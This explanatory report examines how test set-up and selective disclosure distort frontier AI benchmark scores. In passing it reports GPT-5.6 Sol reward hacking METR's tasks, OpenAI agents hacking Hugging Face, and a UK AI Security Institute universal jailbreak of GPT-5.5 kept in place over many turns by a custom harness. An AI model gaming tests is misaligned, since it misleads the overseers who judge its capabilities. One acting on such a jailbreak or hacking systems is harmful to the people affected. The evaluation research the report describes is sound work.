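# How selective benchmark disclosure and sensitivity to the test set-up distort outside assessments of frontier AI models

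## What a benchmark score measures and who produces it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be answering multiple-choice science questions, solving competition mathematics problems or fixing bugs in real software, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Benchmarks matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because few outsiders can examine these models in depth any other way. Customers, journalists and regulators judge a new model largely by its scores, and the first scores they see are usually those the developer publishes when it announces the model.

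Developers choose which benchmark scores to publish. The same model can also score much higher or lower when testers change the software around it, the amount of text it may produce, or the rule for marking its answers.

### The parts of a score

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, an explainer for general readers, writes a score as f(model, settings, harness, scoring). A slightly longer version suits current tests better:

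score = f(tasks, model, harness, reasoning effort, token budget, serving software, scoring rule)

The set-up is everything in a test except the model and the tasks. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model: its prompts, tools and memory, and the loop that feeds results back to it. Reasoning effort is a setting, from none or low to max, that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and the token budget is the largest number of tokens a model may use on one task. Serving software runs the model, delivers requests to it and returns its answers.

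Suppose one of a benchmark's 100 coding tasks is to fix a bug in a public library's software. When a loan spans 29 February, the software calculates the late fine one day short. The model gets the code and a three-sentence bug report, but not the eight tests that will decide its grade.

The harness starts an isolated computer, copies the code onto it and sends the model a prompt containing the bug report, some general instructions and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model writes some private reasoning and then a tool call, in this case to search the code for the word "fine". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model's next tool call is to read a file, and the cycle repeats. At low reasoning effort the model might edit the first suspicious line it finds, while at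 high effort it might first write a small program that reproduces the bug.

Every file and every page of test output stays in the conversation, so by the fortieth round it nears the limit of what the model can take in at once (its context). One harness then drops the oldest messages, including the ones in which the model had already ruled out the date functions as the cause. Another uses compaction, replacing the older part of the session with a summary. Under the harness that drops messages, the model checks the date functions again, which uses more tokens. Its run stops halfway through the repair with a budget of 300,000 tokens but finishes with 500,000.

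The scoring software then runs the eight tests on the repaired code. It doesn't use what the model wrote about its own work. Seven tests pass, and the eighth fails because the code returns a fine of "3" instead of "3.00". The bug report never mentioned a format. An all-or-nothing rule gives the model 0, a proportional rule gives it 0.875, and a reviewer who excludes the eighth test as unfair would give it 1.

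Real benchmarks have contained tests like that eighth one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, that found tests which assumed a file path the instructions hadn't given. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also cover different tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports from public software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, OpenAI ran only 477 of them when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

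OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. Changing only the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles on which one model has two very different scores.

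The software used to serve a model can also affect its score, though this is easier to overlook. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, some hosts cut answers off early and some returned errors. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss 120B performed identically at all three levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point gap between its own interface and the widely supported ChatCompletions interface on tau-bench, which simulates customer service.

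A benchmark score also depends on the test machine's computing resources, including its memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six configurations of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that used the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and differed only in the computing resources available to each task. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher in the uncapped configuration than in the strictest one. Up to about three times the benchmark's specified resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and changes in the success rate stayed within noise. Beyond that point, the model began to solve tasks using methods that a tight limit rules out, such as installing large software libraries. The strictest and uncapped configurations therefore measured somewhat different skills.

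The largest difference here comes from a scoring rule. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reports its results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reward hacked, meaning it gained a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task as intended. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave the model a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

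Ordinary pass rates involve a milder version of the same choice. A model that solves a task 75% of the time will solve it at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but in all three only 42% of the time. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* warns that developers differ in how many attempts they count.

### Who produces scores, and what each can see

Developers have the most access, including to the model itself, its training history, the records of its private reasoning, the server logs and every result they decided not to publish. They can also reserve hardware for a test, and Anthropic notes that outside evaluators cannot easily do this.

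Benchmark owners write the tasks, set the rules and often keep a public leaderboard. They control the test but usually know little about the model. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated time, processor and memory limits, repaired faulty tasks and removed tasks that had become too easy, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 do not measure the same thing.

A third-party evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model. Some use the same public interface as customers. Epoch AI's own results cover only models it can run itself, so they exclude models that are available only to their developers. Epoch AI documents its settings and, for several of its benchmarks, provides a log of every exchange with the model.

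Other evaluators get access before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version it called "railfree", and the raw reasoning. Versions without safeguards matter because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero, just like a model that cannot write one. Raw reasoning helps evaluators tell the two apart. As a condition of access, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

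METR has also had deeper access to AI companies, which is rare. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

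Government institutes get early access to models through agreements with developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. ExecutiveGov reports that developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Participation is voluntary, but when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, the agreements covered every major American frontier developer, by Tom's Hardware's count.

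Researchers classify these arrangements by how much access the evaluator gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send prompts and see outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. These terms are not yet standard. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means access to server logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but not to the model's internals. These records are probably more useful than the internals for examining a disputed benchmark score, because they show which settings applied and where a run broke off.

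*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box access and dependent on the developer's discretion. Evaluators can also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

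### Chance error

Even if nobody touches the set-up, a score contains some luck. The tasks are a sample of all those the benchmark might have contained, and a model's answers vary from run to run. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test of n independent tasks, each ending in a pass or a fail, of which the model passes a share p:

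SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 60% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%. If a second model also scores about 60% on a separate draw of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 6.9 points. A gap would have to exceed 13 or 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

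Testing both models on the same tasks usually narrows this, because an unluckily hard draw then hurts both and largely cancels out of the comparison. If r is the correlation between the two models' results, task by task, the standard error of the difference becomes

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If r = 0.5 in the example, both models solve 48 of the 100 tasks, both fail 28, and each solves 12 that the other misses. Only the 24 tasks on which their results differ help show which model is better (with no correlation there would be 48), and the standard error drops from 6.9 points to 4.9. Pairing would not help if the models' results were uncorrelated, but Miller expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models. Averaging several answers per task reduces the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark of 164 coding problems,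 on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points; pairing and averaging together reduce the error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

The simple formula often gives too small a standard error. It treats tasks as independent, but questions about the same passage in a reading test are not. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one such benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Many papers also run each task only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

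More tasks and more runs reduce chance error, but not errors caused by the set-up. A harness that loses the bug report will keep losing it however many tasks are added. Anthropic makes the same point about computing resources, which add uncertainty that the confidence interval doesn't cover. It advises scepticism towards leaderboard gaps below 3 points until someone has documented and matched the configurations.

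### Missing results and unstated set-ups

Selective disclosure means publishing some benchmark results, or some details of how they were produced, and withholding others. Withholding results distorts outside assessments in a different way from withholding details.

If a developer runs twelve benchmarks and publishes only the seven on which its model leads, all seven scores may be accurate and honestly obtained. The selection is still misleading because it omits the other five scores, which readers cannot work out from the published ones. Third-party evaluation does not automatically fill this gap. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let any participating company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and let all of them redact that information.

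When a benchmark score is published without its test set-up, readers cannot tell what produced it. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI attributed it to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because publishers often omit the prompt and the sampling settings. No common rule requires them to include these details. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the American standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

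Selective disclosure and unstated set-ups need different remedies. Anyone with access to the model can supply a missing result by running the test. Rerunning the test helps much less when a score's set-up is unstated, because it may only produce a different score, and the difference can't be explained until the original tester publishes the settings. A developer can also combine the two problems by trying four harnesses and publishing only the best score, without naming the harness. Readers then don't see three of the results and will attribute the fourth to the model alone.

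## Three views on how a model should be tested

When an evaluator publishes its full set-up, readers can see what produced a score, but not whether the set-up was a sensible choice. Evaluators disagree about which set-up to use. Some give every model the same one, while others give each model the one in which it performs best or the one its customers use. Still others think any single set-up is misleading and want results from several.

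### The same set-up for every model

Supporters of a common set-up treat a benchmark as an experiment in which the evaluator should hold everything but the model fixed. If two models get different scores in different harnesses, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models. SWE-bench follows this approach on its "Bash Only" leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that only lets the model type commands and read the results. Its full leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that make several attempts and review them.

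Epoch AI follows the same principle in its own tests. It leaves each model at its default temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and uses no system prompt (the instructions that usually precede a conversation). For coding, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running all models in one simple loop, on the same 484 tasks and with the same token limits. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, the test machines and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran the key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Otherwise, new models would have had an unfair advantage over models tested with the previous set-up.

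METR faced a similar problem when it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a common suite of 228 tasks, and ran five models on the older tasks in both systems. On the older tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect. Both models did significantly better in Vivaria. METR had to run the same models in both systems to learn that this effect was small compared with that of the new tasks, and that it almost disappeared on the new suite.

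Using the same set-up for every model also limits tinkering. In a newsletter post that gives its writers' own views, Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model "risks hill-climbing", in which a tester adjusts the harness, reruns the benchmark and keeps whatever raised the score. After enough rounds the harness suits those tasks, and the model that got the most rounds comes out ahead.

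The main objection to testing every model in the same harness is that any harness favors some models over others. Developers train their models with particular tools and message formats, so a shared harness will match one model's training more closely than another's.

The best-documented case is gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored 26% in the open harness on the public leaderboard. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, examined the leaderboard's logs and found that the model had made 860 calls to apply_patch, a tool that OpenAI's harness uses to edit files but the leaderboard's harness lacked. When Mavrin prompted gpt-oss without defining any tools, it still tried to call several by name, apparently because of its training. He built a harness with those tools and the message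 format OpenAI had used in training. With this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium effort, close to OpenAI's published scores of 60.7% and 53.2%.

Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so his scores don't show which mattered more. At high effort, when a run overflowed the model's context, he kept restarting it until it reached a final answer, which will have raised the scores. He didn't do this at medium effort, but the scores matched there too.

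OpenAI's advice to its customers also suggests that its models depend on particular interfaces. For GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI (2025) recommended limiting the tools to a terminal and apply_patch. It warned that the model would stop early if the prompt asked for a preamble, a short announcement of what it was about to do. In later guidance, OpenAI called adopting its tools "a major lever" for performance. A common harness that asked every model to announce its plan could therefore lower the Codex models' scores, even though it treated all the models identically.

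*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* describes the problem mathematically. In simplified form, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits a score into two parts:

score(model, harness) = ceiling(harness) − mismatch(model, harness)

The ceiling is the best result any model could get in a given harness, and the mismatch is how far a model falls short of it. Suppose harness A has a ceiling of 80 and harness B a ceiling of 90. A model trained in A has a mismatch of 10 in A and 25 in B, so it scores 70 in A and 65 in B, and B looks like the worse harness. If more training in B cuts the mismatch there to 12, the model scores 78 in B, 8 points above its earlier score in A.

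Two models tested in the same harness have the same maximum achievable score, so their scores differ only in how far each model falls short of it. A model can fall short because it is weak at the task or because it is unfamiliar with the interface, and we can't tell which from the score alone. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, the paper describes changes in presentation that left the best action at every step the same. These changes alone could make a trained model fail most tasks.

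*CoTrace* (2026) reports a similar loss in models whose makers developed the harness alongside the training. Most of the gain from training disappeared when the models ran in a different harness. One version solved 35.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, in its own harness but 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent. It ended 64 tasks without submitting a repair in its own harness and 155 in mini-SWE-agent. Some of that difference may arise because its own harness is better rather than more familiar, since the experiment did not separate the two.

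A harness tuned on one model can also help others. *MemoHarness* (2026) took a harness that an automated search had tuned on GPT-5.3-Codex and ran six other models in it on Terminal-Bench. All six improved, by between 3.8 points (GPT-4.1) and 23.3 points (GLM-5). *Harness^2* (2026) ran a similar test with a harness tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On coding tasks, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only 0.3, so belonging to the same family as the model used for tuning evidently doesn't predict the gain. A good general harness is possible, but the choice between two general harnesses can change the gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.8 by almost 15 points.

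One reply from supporters of a common set-up is to put more than one developer's tools into the shared harness. Epoch AI gives models both a file editor in Anthropic's style and OpenAI's apply_patch, because these come from the two leading interfaces for coding models, which other developers often adopt. It has also added the native versions of OpenAI's tools for models after GPT-5.1, so the harness is no longer strictly identical for every model.

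Another reply is that the strongest models perform well in a plain harness. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% as of September 2026, all in mini-SWE-agent. Models from three developers could therefore fix ordinary bugs in an unfamiliar harness. With scores this close to 100%, however, the benchmark can't show how much a better harness would have helped, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models for that reason. The results also provide little evidence about sessions long enough to overflow a model's context.

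METR tested whether its harnesses held models back, as critics had long suspected. A blog post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, claimed that these harnesses were almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that METR's chart therefore missed much of the real progress. METR mostly uses two general harnesses. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the best one.

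METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. One likely reason Claude Code and Codex did no better is that both are designed for a user who can reply. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more "if you want", although the tests had no user.

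METR tested two models. It says the Claude Code and Codex versions it used were "still rough around the edges", and that GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained for coding, might have done better in Codex than plain GPT-5. METR's tester doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. But a doubling is larger than many gaps between competing models, so the result rules out only a very large advantage for the specialised harnesses.

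METR addresses the interface problem by letting the harness vary a little between models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff try each new model on a small "dev set" of tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run the model on a separate, larger set of tasks that they didn't use for tuning. The scoring and the time-horizon calculation stay the same for all models.

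### The set-up that brings out each model's best

Others want each model tested at its best because they want to know what somebody could get it to do. Customers and criminals will use whatever tools work, and they have no reason to limit themselves to the harness an evaluator chose. If a model fails a task in a poor harness but completes it in a good one, it can do the task, and a report that it can't is wrong.

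OpenAI argues this at length in its May 2026 playbook. The company starts from the claim an evaluation has to support and distinguishes three kinds of claim, each with its own test set-up.

| Claim | Set-up | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools, budget, cost and time, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
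| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses picked in advance | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, token efficiency and known limitations |
| A model's safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack that the adversary in question could mount, including any harness built for it | The safeguards under test, the method of attack, the harness and the attacker's budget |

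Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks in a simple harness, and a rival completes 30% in the same harness. These results support a comparison between the two models, but they don't show that the first model can't do the other 60% of the tasks, because nobody has tested it with better tools. When the claim is about what a model can do, OpenAI counts failures that a better set-up would have avoided as a measurement failure. If the score is still rising at the largest budget an evaluator can provide, OpenAI wants the report to call it a lower bound.

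Its main example is that GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. An attack may take hundreds of steps, and a harness without compaction may drop a password that the model found early but needs only near the end. An evaluator who left compaction out would have understated the attack capability available to OpenAI's customers.

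Training and harness also go together here. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that earlier model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. A harness without compaction would not have used an ability that OpenAI had deliberately trained into the model. Compaction might do less for a model without such training, and OpenAI limits the point to "certain models".

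For safeguards, the playbook describes a test of GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single prompting pattern that made the model produce harmful cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern and kept it in place over many turns. A tester who typed the same requests one at a time might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

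OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If attempts are independent and a success is easy to recognise, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An attack that works 5% of the time and costs $40 per attempt costs $800 per success on average. Many criminals could easily afford that, even though a score of 5% looks reassuring.

The weakness of this approach is that "strongest credible" doesn't specify how much effort is enough. One evaluator might spend two days tuning a harness and another two months. A developer knows its own model best and can help with it in ways its rivals can't or won't match. The results then partly measure how much work went into tuning the set-up for each model. OpenAI concedes that a harness optimised for every task and system would be ideal but is "currently impractical".

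The usual reply is to restrict what the tuning may use. METR keeps a separate dev set so that testers can't tune a harness on the scored tasks. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to all customers, if testers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's own safeguard is to label a comparison between separately optimised set-ups as a comparison of whole systems. This is honest, but it doesn't establish which model is better, and many readers will leave out the label when they repeat the score.

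### Codex as the minimum

OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, the product its customers rely on, as a "common floor". Evaluators may also use other harnesses, including stronger ones built by others. The request has some merit. If customers get better results from Codex than an evaluator gets from a bare interface, the evaluator's result understates the capabilities the public already has.

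The playbook also gives the open-source Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, as an example of a fixed harness for comparing different developers' coding systems. This is harder to defend than its other suggestion about Codex, because OpenAI trains models to use Codex's tools and tells customers that these tools improve results. In a comparison run in Codex, Anthropic's or Google's model might call tools that weren't there, as gpt-oss did on the public leaderboard. Stronger models may adapt better than gpt-oss did, but the playbook gives no results for rival models in Codex. An evaluator could settle this by running OpenAI's and rival models in both Codex and an independent harness. If OpenAI's lead were larger in Codex, Codex would be a poor choice for comparisons.

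OpenAI has an interest in how models are tested. Higher scores help it sell models, and a standard test that runs in Codex would make its software more familiar to evaluators and their readers. Its influence over standards is also growing. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria for assessing AI systems, and presents the playbook as an account of what evaluators need to disclose. Evaluators also depend on OpenAI for early access, which makes its requests difficult to ignore. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, needed the company's approval to publish.

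OpenAI's interest doesn't always favour higher scores, however. On a test of cyberattacks, a high score gives regulators, and the company itself, a reason to restrict the model. A developer that wanted to look safe would prefer evaluators to use a weak harness, and OpenAI is asking them to use a strong one. Codex CLI is also open source, so anyone can inspect or change it. OpenAI has taken the list of things to disclose into its standards work without mentioning Codex. That list would be useful whoever had written it, but the case for Codex as a shared harness needs evidence from somebody with less at stake.

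### Several set-ups, reported as a curve or a range

If a score depends on the harness and the budget, a single result covers only one combination of the two. Evaluators could instead publish results for several combinations. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for METR to report results from both its general harness and the developers' products. The playbook's option of a fixed set of harnesses, picked in advance, would allow much the same thing. Epoch AI already publishes results from Claude Code and Codex alongside those from its simple loop.

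Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* also plots accuracy against cost. A line joins the systems that no other system beats on both cost and accuracy, and bars show the lowest and highest results across repeated runs. A reader with a small budget and one who needs the highest possible accuracy can use the same chart to choose different systems.

A pass rate by itself can hide large differences in token use. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates in different harnesses were within 8 percentage points of each other, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Judged by pass rates alone, the harnesses look nearly interchangeable, yet a customer paying by the token would have paid far more to use one of them. Fifty tasks are too few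 to show much about the smaller gaps in pass rates, but chance is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference in tokens.

The first objection to all this is the amount of work. METR runs each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model and takes at least one to two weeks. Testing each model with three harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort would take about 9,000 runs. Beyond the computing, several people check any run that looks like reward hacking. METR already skips some notable models for lack of capacity, and nine times as much work per model would make it skip more. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

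Some of the extra information takes little additional work to get, though. When METR compared harnesses, it plotted score against tokens from existing runs by counting every run that hadn't finished by a given number of tokens as a failure. One set of runs at a large budget can therefore give an estimate for every smaller budget. The estimate is probably too low for small budgets, since a model told it has 8 million tokens left uses them less sparingly than it might with 1 million. Different harnesses need separate runs, but an evaluator could test the full range of harnesses on a sample of tasks and use one standard set-up for the rest.

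The other objection is that people want one number. Journalists need a headline, buyers need a ranking, and a policymaker may need a threshold. Evaluators meet this demand. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks that are combined into a single index, with scores for 264 models. When METR gives a range, readers tend to forget it. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, but "320 minutes" is much easier to repeat. Replying to the complaint that METR's chart hides this uncertainty, a METR researcher accepted in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that the real fix was probably to present it better.

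A range also lets a developer quote the top figure and a competitor the bottom one, both accurately. Supporters of ranges can answer that an evaluator may still publish a headline figure, provided it fixes the set-up for that figure before testing and prints the range beside it. That would satisfy most people who need a ranking, but it would also bring back the argument over which set-up to use for the headline figure.

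### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

The disagreement is partly about what a test is for, and no experiment will resolve that part. A buyer choosing between two models needs a different test from an official worried about cyberattacks. But the three views also rest on different expectations about how models behave, which evaluators can check.

A common set-up is good enough for comparing models if changing the harness mostly moves their scores up or down together and hardly changes their order. GLM-5's large gains suggest that the order can change, at least between models of different strength. It matters just as much whether unfamiliar interfaces hold back the strongest models or only weaker ones. The clearest evidence of harm comes from gpt-oss and from research models trained in a single harness. The leading models do well in mini-SWE-agent, but on a benchmark that has become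 too easy for them.

It is also unclear whether developers' own harnesses beat good general ones when no human is involved. METR found no sign of this with two models that are now old, but OpenAI reports a clear benefit from compaction on long attacks. The answer may depend largely on the length of the task. If scores level off within a budget that evaluators can afford, they can measure a model's best performance and report it as a single figure. Otherwise, any single figure is a lower bound, and a curve would be more accurate.

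## Whether developers' choice of published results misleads outsiders

When developers launch a model, they decide which scores to publish. Critics say they choose benchmarks, rival models and model versions that make their own model look good, so outsiders overrate each new model. Defenders answer that the published scores are mostly correct and that developers often have good reasons to leave others out. Both sides can be right, because correct scores can still mislead readers if less favourable ones are missing.

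### What developers put in their announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, seven of them Western (including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) and four Chinese. The study recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in each model's main announcement, usually a press release or blog post. For 112 of the models, the announcement mentioned at least one benchmark.

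The researchers then merged variants of the same test under one name and counted different sizes of a model as one release. They classified each benchmark by what its creators claim it measures, because developers describe the same test in different ways. One researcher did the classifying, and all three discussed the results.

The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. About 86% appeared in the announcements of three developers or fewer. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 47% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

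Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a coding benchmark, but only 54% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In 36 cases, a developer tested its model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work "less as standardized measurement tools and more as flexible narrative devices".

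Their data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. An outsider can't compare two models on a benchmark that only one developer reports. But the researchers couldn't see unpublished results, so they can't tell how often a developer left out a bad one. Some of the variety in reported benchmarks has legitimate causes. The 139 models include generators of images, audio and video, which need their own tests, and 28% of the benchmarks only came out in 2025. The study also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers may report more results.

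One way to limit a developer's freedom to choose results is to look only at tests that its rivals also report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to choose which benchmarks to check for faults. It keeps those cited in the release reports of at least two of five models, which include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Buyers could sensibly use the same filter, although it favours older tests and would remove most of the 231.

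### How selection creates a lead

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the developer of one runs both on 20 benchmarks. The gaps between the models, measured as the developer's score minus the rival's, are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer publishes only the eight results with the gaps most favorable to its own model.

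On average, those eight gaps will be 5.6, 4.2, 3.4, 2.8, 2.2, 1.8, 1.3 and 0.9 points, so the model appears to lead by an average of about 2.8 points. In general,

expected lead = σ × m(k, n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gaps and m(k, n) is the expected average of the k largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. Here m(8, 20) is 0.93, and 3 × 0.93 is 2.8. If the developer published 16 of the 20 results, the apparent lead would be 1.0 point. With 12 it would be 1.9, and with only four it would be 4.0.

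There is an 87% chance that all eight published results are wins. A standard significance test of the average lead would be misleading, because it assumes the eight results are a random sample, but the developer chose them. With a standard error of 3/√8, or 1.06 points, the 2.8-point lead would appear statistically significant. Under the same selection, a model that was really 2 points worse than its rival would still show an average lead of 0.8 points.

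The rival's developer can do the same with the eight results at the other end of the list. Its model then also leads by 2.8 points, and the two announcements share no benchmarks. If developers chose results this way, we would expect the fragmentation that Baack and colleagues found, but developers with different customers would also produce it.

If the gaps vary only by chance, an outsider who reruns the eight published tests will see the lead shrink towards zero. If they vary because one model is really better at law and the other at coding, the outsider will confirm all eight results but won't be able to tell that the models are equal overall without the other 12 results.

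Low scores may also be the most useful to outsiders. *More than Marketing?* (2024) draws on interviews with people who use benchmarks in research, product development and policy. They treated scores as an initial indicator, and a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. A developer that publishes only good scores withholds the scores these people are most likely to act on.

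### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A developer can also choose which version of a model to enter. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes on which of two models' answers is better. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second in April 2025. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", not the standard model.

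LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version of Maverick gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, it dropped from second to fifth. LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd. Meta had used the word "experimental" in the model's name, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

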